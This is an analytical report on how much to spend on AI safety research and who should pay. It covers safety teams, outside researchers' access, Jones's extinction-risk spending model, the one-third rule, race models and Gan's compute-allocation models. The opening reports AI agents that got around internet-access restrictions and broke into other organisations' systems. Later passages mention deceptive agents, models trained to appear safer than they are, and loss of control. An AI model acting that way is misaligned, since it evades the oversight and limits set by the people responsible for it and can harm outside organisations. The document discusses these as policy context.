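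The training pauses are even harder to credit to safety staff. In September OpenAI stopped training some of its most capable models on tasks involving external tools, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says the company was strengthening its safeguards in the meantime. Noticing what the agent did was useful safety or security work, but an incident prompted the pause. Anthropic delayed its next training run until January after break-ins by its own agents. Both companies had safety teams when their agents got into other organisations' systems, and those teams didn't prevent it.

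Cancelling a release also leaves some of the risk. Jain said that OpenAI's bar is particularly high for models it releases to users, so a model that misses it might still be used inside the company, where a deceptive agent could also do damage. The safety team's influence would be better tested if a model failed its evaluations in a quiet year, while a competitor was about to release a better one.

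### Paying researchers outside the companies

Independent researchers don't depend on a frontier developer for their salaries, but they have access to much less information. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists records of how users and models interact, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust models, and internal test results among the things companies keep to themselves. An outsider can show in an experiment that a model gives dangerous advice, but only the company can find out how often it has given that advice to real people.

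Access has probably worsened in some respects. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its latest two releases, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), citing that year's AI Index.

Outside researchers are freer to publish, unless they need a company's help. Strauss and colleagues say that universities working with AI companies typically get tightly restricted access and need the company's approval to publish. Company researchers need that approval too, and the companies increasingly keep their findings internal. A result that stays inside one company can make that company's models safer, but not its competitors' models.

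Strauss and colleagues compared the research of five companies and six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 18 percent of the company papers and 13 percent of the university papers as safety and reliability research, a much broader category than the one in the 2024 review. Company work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise once models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. The university share was slightly higher, at 6 percent, and only the universities still paid attention to bias.

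Company research also gets more attention. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies' papers on generative AI averaged about 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. The companies' fame explains some of that gap, but independent researchers may well have more trouble getting the people who train models to believe their findings.

Independent researchers can have conflicts of interest too. An outside evaluator paid by a developer may judge it leniently to win the next contract, as some financial auditors have done with their clients. Academics can describe ordinary capability research as safety research to win a grant, which Ren and colleagues name as one source of safetywashing. Strauss and colleagues, whose funding comes from foundations, recommend more access for outside researchers like themselves.

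The proposal is still a good one. Developers already record how their models behave in use, and they could give approved researchers a standard way to study those records. The developers would probably need some legal protection first, because the records could be used against them in court. Researchers would also have to protect users' privacy.

Money inside a company seems best spent on work that needs unreleased models or changes to training. Outside money has a clearer advantage in evaluations, because the company has an interest in the result, and in subjects where the company may prefer not to know the answer, such as deliberately misaligned models. A funder who pays for outside evaluations should try to secure access to the models and the right to publish before hiring anyone, because independent researchers may otherwise have little to study.

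## How much spending the risk would justify

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates that the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of its GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. But his model seems to count only one year of a cost that people would pay for ten years, and correcting this reduces the justified spending to zero at his starting values. Very large spending still looks justified if the risk is closer to 5 percent than to the 1 percent he assumes, or if people care about the next generation. His model can't be used to work out how much a company should spend, and it doesn't support the best-known rule for companies, which would give a third of AI research budgets to safety.

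### A life valued at $10 million

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

On the same reasoning, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth

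$$0.01 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$100{,}000$$

a person, which is more than the average American's share of GDP, about $85,000. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, spreads this over the 10 or 20 years before the danger might arrive and gets 5 to 10 percent of income a year. He compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

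The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that even on very low estimates of the risk, society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. That comparison assumes the payment guarantees a good outcome. Safety research can't guarantee one, so the amount worth spending also depends on how much risk the money removes.

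### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical American who divides her income $y$ between consumption $c$ and spending on safety $x$. She maximises

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad \text{where } c + x = y.$$

Here $u(c)$ is her satisfaction from consumption before the danger arrives, $\delta(x)$ is the chance that AI kills everyone, and $V$ is her satisfaction from the rest of her life if it doesn't. The factor $\beta$ reduces the weight of $V$ because that satisfaction comes later. She is entirely selfish, so $V$ leaves out other people and future generations.

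Spending lowers the risk according to

$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0\, e^{-ax}.$$

The risk is $\delta_0$ with no spending. Spending can remove at most a share $\phi$ of it, and $a$ measures how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. To set $a$, Jones asks what fraction $\xi$ of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. If the danger arrives after $T$ years, $a = -T\ln(1-\xi)$.

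| Assumption | Starting value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending ($\delta_0$) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove ($\phi$) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove ($\xi$) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Years until the danger arrives ($T$) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

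At the starting values, a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

She should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption she gives up is worth as much to her as the safety it buys:

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V.$$

In Jones's version, each lost dollar hurts more as she gets poorer. The best share of income to spend each year, $s$, then satisfies

$$e^{as} = a\,\phi\,\delta_0\, v\,(1-s)^2,$$

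where $v$ is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. $10 million is about 180 years of average consumption. Jones reduces this because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives, and discounting brings $v$ down to about 122. The solution is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. Jones chose the ranges himself, and nobody has measured how much of the risk money can remove, so the 65 percent is not the probability that spending 1 percent is right. In the January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1 percent "is optimal" in most of his scenarios. By March he had softened this to "can be justified".

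### Small risks and spending that barely works

In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. In fewer than 2 percent, it was above zero but below 1 percent of GDP, so the answer was nearly always either nothing or at least 1 percent of GDP. With Jones's starting values for the other inputs, his formula gives 1 percent of GDP when the risk is 0.26 percent and nothing when it is 0.24 percent. People who disagree slightly about the risk could therefore disagree about whether to spend anything at all.

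The best share is also zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, or if spending could remove less than about 12 percent of the total risk. Halving the risk to 0.5 percent still leaves the best share at 8.3 percent, and lowering the effect of spending a year's GDP from 50 to 20 percent leaves it at 7.2 percent, but making both changes reduces it to zero.

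Timing matters less over the range Jones considers. If the danger is 5 years away, the formula gives 16.9 percent of GDP a year, compared with 10.2 percent if it is 20 years away. The figure is lower with more time because the country can spread the work out and today's 40-year-old would have fewer years of life to lose.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks beside the assumed effectiveness of spending in his conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He also questioned the surveys behind common estimates of the risk. In the largest, of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, complained that it asked many of its questions from an "existential-risk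 perspective". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Either objection to the risk estimates, if accepted, would justify a lower $\delta_0$.

### Counting all ten years of the cost

Jones's own simple calculation does not justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP. Doing so every year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 per person.

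The formula seems to mix two units of time. It measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the share $s$ applies to a period of $T$ years, so the cost should be $T$ times as large. Correcting this means dividing the right-hand side by $T$:

$$e^{as} = \frac{a}{T}\,\phi\,\delta_0\, v\,(1-s)^2.$$

The table compares the two versions for a danger ten years away, with half the risk removable.

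| Risk without spending | Removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Best share of GDP a year, Jones's formula | Best share, counting all ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 20% | 7.2% | 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 52% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 39% | 15.8% |

With the correction and the other starting values unchanged, the risk has to exceed about 2.4 percent, instead of 0.24 percent, before any spending is worthwhile. Probably more than four in five of Jones's simulations would also give an optimal spending level of zero, since none of them assumes a risk above 2 percent. His conclusion that even a 1 percent risk justifies large spending by selfish people therefore depends on spending being considerably more effective at reducing the risk than he assumed. Someone who accepts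 the survey's medians can still justify spending 8 to 16 percent of GDP a year if the danger is ten years away and spending is as effective as Jones's starting values imply.

A break-even test is easier to apply and doesn't need an assumed curve. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing them all by more than 1 in 3.4 million. Jones's starting values imply a smaller reduction, about 1 in 9 million, so the spending would fail this test.

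Early safety spending could well do better than that. Jones's curve is almost straight over the first few hundred billion dollars, so on that curve the first billion is hardly more useful than the hundredth. If returns to research diminish as quickly as most of the estimates in section 6 suggest, the first billion should do much more. Hiring 1,000 researchers at $1 million each would pass the test if a year of their work lowered the risk by 1 in 3 million. That seems plausible, though nobody knows how to measure such a small change.

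### Adding concern for other people

Jones also tries a version in which the typical American cares about one future generation as large as the present population. This raises his answer from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. When all ten years of cost are counted, it rises from zero to about 5 percent, so modest concern for the future may be enough to justify large spending even at a 1 percent risk.

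A later extension of the model, in which people divide their income among consumption, foreign aid and AI safety, adds concern for strangers alive today. What countries spend on life-saving aid shows how much they value foreigners' lives, and safety research would protect all 8 billion people at once. In the extension, a rough version of Jones's calculation gives 1.8 percent of GDP, and the added concern raises this to 4 percent. The 1.8 percent has the same problem with units, so for a danger ten years away both figures should probably be about a tenth as large. The roughly twofold increase is more useful than either figure.

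Foreign aid is imperfect evidence of concern for strangers, because governments also use it to win allies and trade. The extension tries to allow for this by counting only spending meant to save lives. Other government spending suggests that voters and politicians put a low value on preventing extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) estimates that American work on deflecting asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere, cost at most $3 billion and lowered the ten-year risk to Americans by about 12 in a million. That would be the right amount to spend if each American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones.

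Chevalier suggests two explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may have trouble judging very small probabilities. The second seems more likely, since only 9 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey opposed asteroid defence by NASA. If so, the low spending is a poor guide to how much governments should spend on AI safety, though it suggests they will spend too little.

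### The claim that funding is a thousand times too low

A popular claim about how neglected AI safety is also rests on Jones's result. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, the forum user Impatient_Longtermist (2025) put global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million and said the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000. The post equates the recommended range with 1 to 8 percent of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but $1.5 trillion is only about 5 percent.

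The $100 million spending figure is too low for 2026. Safety compute at Anthropic and researchers outside the companies together cost roughly $800 million to $1.3 billion a year (Section 3). On that basis, the smallest recommended sum would be about 220 to 360 times current spending. That ratio is still very large, but it leaves out safety spending at all other companies and relies on the same ten-year mistake as Jones's result.

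Another objection, from a commenter on the post, was that $10 million would save about 2,000 lives if spent on charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, some of which save a life for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones addresses governments deciding how much to spend on protecting their own citizens, for which $10 million a life is the standard value. That defence is fair, but a donor who values all lives equally has to apply a stricter test. $10 billion given to such charities would save 2 million lives if they could all keep expanding at that price, which they probably couldn't. To match that, $10 billion of safety research would have to lower the risk to 8 billion people by 0.025 percentage points, about 85 times the reduction that the break-even test for Americans requires.

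Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction each dollar would buy, and worried that spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than spending nothing. People who work on AI risk already accuse each other of making it worse. Jones's formula doesn't allow for spending that raises the risk. A government could reduce the chance of doing harm by increasing spending over several years and checking results along the way, but that would make it hard to reach $290 billion soon.

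### The proposal to spend a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. *Science* published the paper in May 2024, but the call was already public in October 2023, when Insurance Journal (2023) reported it a week before the AI Safety Summit in Britain. A statement by scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, IDAIS (2023), asked leading developers for the same minimum.

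Bengio and colleagues list a wide range of work for this money, including reducing bias and defending society against cyberattacks and influence operations. A company could therefore count towards the third some spending that isn't safety research as defined in section 1.

They argue clearly for spending much more, because they think the potential harm is very great, being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and more computing power alone won't solve the main safety problems. But they don't base the figure of one third on any estimate of risk or of what research can achieve. Their only reason for that share is that it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the other two thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities, so this reason supports a third only loosely.

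A fixed share does have practical advantages. It is easy to remember, it adjusts to companies of very different sizes, and it makes safety spending grow automatically with capability research. A company required to spend a third of its research budget on safety would have to spend another $1 on safety for every $2 it added to capability research, which would work like a 50 percent surcharge. Someone who wants development to slow down may consider this the rule's best feature.

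The main objection is that neither the risk nor the usefulness of safety research rises in proportion to a company's budget. A company building a weather-forecasting model might have little safety work worth doing, while a frontier developer about to train a model that could automate its own research might need to spend well over a third. If safety teams ran out of good projects at 15 percent, any further spending up to a third would be wasted.

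A ratio is also a poor measure of how much safety research is done. Larkfield, the invented company of section 1, spends $160 million on safety out of $2.8 billion of research. It could reach a third by cutting its other research to $320 million, which would slow its progress but add no safety work. More realistically, it could relabel existing projects as safety work. *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies would pay for commercially useful safety work anyway, so they would probably use that work to meet a quota before funding any that helps only with rare disasters.

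The one-third figure seems more useful as a negotiating demand than as an estimate of the right amount. A company could instead agree to pay for specific safety work before each increase in capability, with outside reviewers judging whether the work was enough. That would tie spending more closely to the risk, but the reviewers would need far better access than companies have given them so far.

### Why a national figure doesn't give a company's share

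One percent of American GDP is about 4.6 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company could not pay for such a programme alone. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1 percent, or about $100 billion, straightforward to justify, but even that is more than that yearly revenue. Lashkari estimated that all American AI investment came to about 1 percent of GDP, so spending 1 percent on safety would have matched it.

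In Jones's model, one typical person pays for the spending and gets all the benefit. The model has no companies, and Chevalier points out that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. Some of the money could go to things other than research by AI companies, such as vaccines, defences against cyberattacks, or government inspectors. Lashkari adds that it is hard to separate safety spending from slower AI development, since many proposed safety measures would also slow companies down.

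To work out what one company owes, we would need to know how much risk that company adds and how much of it the company could remove. Suppose a planned model would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone in the United States. At $10 million a life, that is an expected loss of

$$340\text{ million} \times \$10\text{ million} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = \$34\text{ billion}.$$

If $1 billion of safety work would halve the added risk, the work would be worth $17 billion to Americans, and the company should either do it or not release the model. This holds whether the company's research budget is $2 billion or $20 billion, and whatever share of GDP the country should spend on safety.

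However, the company would receive little of that $17 billion, because almost all of the benefit would go to people who don't own its shares or buy its products. It can also argue that if it held back its model, a competitor would release a similar one and the risk would hardly change. Jones told Gilson (2026) that each company may think it is safer than the others and should therefore keep competing.

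## Who would pay, and whether one company can act alone

A company that spends more on safety pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public. In one model of three competing companies, a limit that almost stops capability research reduces risk about a quarter as much when it applies to one company as when it applies to all three. Industry-wide rules could therefore do much more, but enforcing them would require distinguishing compute used for safety from compute used for capabilities, and every proposal for doing that has gaps.

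### Why rivals spend too little

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from section 1, has one rival, Eastmoor. A disaster caused by either company's AI would destroy both businesses, each worth $30 billion. Either company could spend another $100 million on safety and lower the chance of a disaster by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth

$$0.0025 \times \$30\text{ billion} = \$75\text{ million}$$

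to each of them. A company that does this alone also falls behind and loses $40 million of business to the other.

| Who spends more on safety | Larkfield's net gain | Eastmoor's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only Larkfield | −$65 million | $115 million |
| Only Eastmoor | $115 million | −$65 million |
| Both | $50 million | $50 million |

Larkfield does better by not spending, whatever Eastmoor does. If Eastmoor spends nothing, Larkfield avoids a loss of $65 million, and if Eastmoor spends, Larkfield gains $115 million instead of $50 million. Eastmoor is in the same position, so neither spends, although both would be better off if both did, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

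The two companies could solve their problem with an enforceable agreement, but it still wouldn't account for the benefit to everyone else. Suppose the disaster would also cost the public $1 trillion, so that each company's programme is worth another $2.5 billion to the public. If the programme cost $200 million per company, Larkfield and Eastmoor would refuse it even under an agreement, because each would get only $150 million of benefit, although the public benefit would be more than twelve times the cost.

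The dilemma depends on the numbers. If each programme lowered the risk by 0.5 percentage points, Larkfield would gain $10 million by acting alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate the winner's gains, and that racing increases several risks and makes opponents more likely to race too.

A company that accepted those arguments might still speed up when it saw a rival pull ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect, though behaviour in a simplified race is only a rough guide to what a company's board would do.

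Safety spending can even give a company a reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that can arise when competitors invest different amounts in safety research. A company that has invested more than its rivals has some reason to think its AI would be the safest, and so to want to finish first.

### What happens with more competitors

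*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. In the model, when the same industry resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

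They also find that each company expects to gain from someone achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level, and that above this level companies race even though each expects to lose from it.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the winner gets $1 trillion, and there is a 30 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every company's owners the equivalent of $1 trillion. With two equal companies, each expects

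$$0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \$1{,}000\text{ billion} - 0.3 \times \$1{,}000\text{ billion} = \$50\text{ billion}.$$

With five companies, each has a one in five chance of the prize and expects to lose $160 billion. But the owners of a company that dropped out would expect to lose $300 billion if the other four carried on at the same risk, so each company stays in. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

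This would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to develop it. A rule that also binds their rivals can leave them all better off, so executives can sincerely want regulation out of self-interest.

In this model, one company can do some good alone. If it convincingly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A cautious public AI project could have a similar effect. These results are theoretical, assume that being first is enormously valuable, and give only the direction of the effect, not its size.

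### Gan's model of one regulated developer

Gan sets competition aside and asks how a regulator should divide one developer's compute. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that with a starting split of 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, the takeoff lasts 18 months and there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI. Both figures come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

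The danger in any month depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much the developer knows about safety. The monthly dangers add up to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. Safety knowledge $S$ multiplies the danger by $e^{-S}$. At the 5 percent share, $S$ grows by about 0.086 a month, so after a year the danger at any given capability and rate of improvement is 36 percent of what it would be without that knowledge.

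A safety share of $s$ multiplies the rate of learning by

$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}.$$

This is the curve from section 1, on which doubling the safety share raises learning by about a fifth. Raising the share to 14.8 percent gives

$$y(0.148) = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{2.96} \approx 1.36,$$

or 36 percent more learning. That is a modest return on nearly three times the compute, but it accumulates. After a year, the danger would be 25 percent of its unprotected level instead of 36 percent.

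The 14.8 percent comes from a limit on what customers lose. Gan lets the regulator take away 11.5 percent of the value of the services that customers would receive during the takeoff period. He assumes that this value rises with the square root of their compute, so the regulator can cut their share of compute from 45 to 35.2 percent, a 22 percent reduction, and give the difference to safety.

| How the developer divides its compute, with research at 50% | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe |
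|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 5% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 58% |
| One change during the period | 25.8% for about a year, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Customers lose the same total value under each of the last three rules. Spending early lowers the risk more because knowledge gained at the start makes every later model safer. Customers also lose less from it at that stage, when the company has fewer chips and its models are worse.

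The AI Futures Project would prefer most of any slowdown to come late in the takeoff, when more capable AI systems could help with alignment. Gan's starting case doesn't include such help, since a month of safety work adds the same knowledge at every stage. In his model, safety's compute would grow relative to customers' compute only if the productivity of safety research rose more than threefold over the period. That is possible if AI systems take over much of the research, so the advice to spend early is less certain than the table suggests.

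If the model starts from a lower risk, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at the starting split, the twelve-stage rule lowers that chance to 14 percent. The rule roughly halves the cumulative hazard in both cases, which summarizes the result better than the falls of 24 and 11 percentage points.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

The extra safety compute can also come from capability research. Each percentage point that the regulator moves from research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by about 0.11 months, or three days, which gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives. In Gan's calculation, taking a point from research therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than taking one from customers.

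However, that delay makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up once the takeoff is over. How much the wait for chips harms them depends on how many of those chips could serve them.

Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from research, by the hazard each removes per unit of service that customers lose. The figure for customers is 0.084. The figure for research depends on the share of all compute that customers could use after the takeoff. If that share is 95 percent, the figure is 0.062, so the compute should come from customers. If it is 45 percent, the figure is 0.111, so some should come from research too. The two sources are equally good at 63.5 percent.

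Section 5's threshold of about 64 percent is different because it applies to the share of compute that capability research uses today. Returns to research compute diminish, so a company that devotes most of its chips to research loses less time by giving up a percentage point of its compute. If research uses 65 percent of compute, the delay falls from 0.11 to 0.09 months per point, and research is the better source of compute even if customers could use all the freed chips.

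Anthropic's accounts are evidence for this, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. They are not conclusive, for the reasons given in section 5. Gan adds that a regulator should not further limit customers who already get less compute than they would buy.

The conclusion depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers and on the size of the sacrifice. When Gan replaced the square root with a fourth root, which means that customers care much more about the last chips they lose, research became the better source in every case. With a power of three quarters, customers became the better source even if they could use only 45 percent of compute later. Once the regulator takes more than about 30 percent of the value of customers' services, capability research should contribute no matter how much compute customers could use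 later.

### How far to trust the model

All these results come from one preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, though he checked the output himself. The risks are assumed, and he describes the numbers as a conditional scenario.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, for example because the final AI helps to align its successors. In a test where the danger continued afterwards, a constant rule that took all its extra safety compute from customers left a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Safety spending still helped, but mostly by postponing the disaster.

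The results also weaken when safety work advances capability. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten without this spillover, a regulator that had to choose a constant rule in advance did almost as well as one that knew which version was true. With spillover, the chosen rule could leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed choice would. A regulator would therefore gain a lot from knowing how much of a company's safety work also improves its models, but this is what outsiders find hardest to judge.

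Finally, the developer has no competitor that reacts to it. Gan represents the risk that a rival might overtake the developer only by limiting each delay to 12 months.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies in the same takeoff period. Each chooses how much compute to give to capability research, while safety stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

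A company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this is

$$3 \times 0.0025 + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.083.$$

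If the three companies chose one research share together to maximise their joint value, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. Each would then count the whole hazard instead of a third of it, and none could gain a lead. Gan set $\kappa$ to make competing companies put 50 percent of their compute into research, which means that speed is an assumption of the model rather than a finding.

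He then holds one company to a lower research share and lets its two rivals respond.

| Limit on research share | Rivals' research share if only one company is bound | Chance of catastrophe, one company bound | Chance of catastrophe, all three bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down a little, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the strictest limit on one company would still have lowered the risk to about 61 percent, so their slowing down lowers it by only about four more percentage points. With other prizes, rivals might speed up instead. Acting alone does lower the risk in this model, but a company would have to give up nearly all its capability research to achieve 27 percent of what a common rule would.

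That common rule would set the research share at 0.06 percent, almost stopping capability research and stretching the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months. If the companies would accept no more than a 12-month delay, the best common share is 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

Requiring more safety research without limiting speed helps less than one might hope. In Gan's model, when all three companies have to give safety 25 percent of their compute, they see the race as less dangerous and put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 40 percent when every company limits capability research to 5 percent and keeps safety at 5 percent. The model exaggerates this effect because its companies earn nothing from customers during the race and so are willing to leave them with no compute. A real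 company would have to keep enough chips serving customers to pay its bills. Still, the result is a good reason to ask where a company's extra safety compute will come from.

### Ways to make every company contribute

| Measure | Who would pay | How to tell safety compute from capability compute |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute share | The company, its customers, or both | Require the company to publish work done with safety compute |
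| Tax on AI chips | Chip buyers and probably their customers | Unnecessary for collecting the tax; needed for spending the revenue on safety |
| Disclosure rules | No one has to spend more on safety | Companies label jobs and auditors check them |
| Industry agreement | Members and perhaps their customers | Members adopt one definition and share an auditor |

The AI Futures Project proposes that American companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent and rise as regulators learned to run it, and companies could meet it partly by donating compute to non-profit safety groups. The project spent about a week on its proposals and calls them tentative.

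Companies would have to publish the results of everything they ran on their safety compute, and most of the code. A company that used that compute for capability research would pay for the work and then share it with its competitors, so the auditors would not have to decide whether each experiment was really about safety.

This avoids the labelling problem, but it has drawbacks. A company might keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the research less relevant to the models it sells. The proposal therefore allows exceptions for code that would reveal a model's design, and auditors could approve others. Publication also proves only that a company did some work in the open, so auditors who checked nothing else would have to accept a pointless safety experiment. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could instead verify the purpose of the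 work directly and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability findings.

A company could also get around the customer minimum by selling model access to another firm that used it to produce training data, then buying the data back. To prevent this, the project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes incentives that would apply only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then be encouraged to move compute and staff from the risky work to serving customers, building applications, or making the automation safer. This avoids taxing harmless research, but regulators would have to agree on the threshold in advance and notice when a company crossed it.

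A tax on AI chips would be simpler to collect, because the rate could be the same however the buyer used them. Gan notes that Jones raises the possibility of using such a tax to fund safety research. If Anthropic kept spending on compute at its third-quarter rate, a 5 percent tax on that spending would raise about $2 billion a year. That is more than seven times section 3's cost estimate for all the technical safety researchers outside the four companies in McAleese's count.

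Someone would still have to decide which projects to fund with the tax revenue, although judging a grant proposal is easier than inspecting every job in a data centre. If safety compute were exempt from the tax, companies would save money on every job they labelled as safety work, and the government would then need auditors to check those labels.

If there are few enough companies, the tax could also raise the risk once AGI arrives, unless the government spent the revenue well. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. But with that few companies, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the resources on safety. With many companies, the tax would lower that risk.

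Disclosure rules would require less of companies. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies report how they divide their compute, any safety incidents, and whether they trained their models to appear safer than they are. It doubts that a company would report this alone, since its competitors would benefit. Anthropic has published its 6 percent figure, but it labelled the computing jobs itself. Mandatory reporting would need common labels and auditors who could open a sample of jobs and see what the researchers were testing.

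Publishing a safety share could embarrass a company that spends little on safety, but it wouldn't change what the company gains by being first. Publishing capability findings would change that gain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every company immediately released everything it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and hold some work back, and foreign competitors would get the findings too.

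Companies could instead agree among themselves on a safety share or a limit on research. Such an agreement would be fragile, because a company could improve its chance of winning by secretly breaking it, and its rivals might be slow to notice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that competitors see a company's internal models only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh, whose similar model Gan describes, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. An outside auditor with access to every member's compute records would help. The White House Accord provides for auditors, but it sets neither a safety share nor a speed limit.

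Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it restricts anticompetitive agreements between rivals. American law treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently, under a "rule of reason" that weighs benefits against harm. Gan thinks there is a case for distinguishing safety standards and limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless.

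The legal risk could depend on where the compute comes from. If rivals agreed to fund safety by serving customers less, they would be restricting output, and prices would probably rise. An agreement to slow capability research would leave more compute for customers now but delay better products. Either agreement could attract a lawsuit, though the first looks harder to defend. The companies would also have to give their compute plans to the auditor without showing them to each other.

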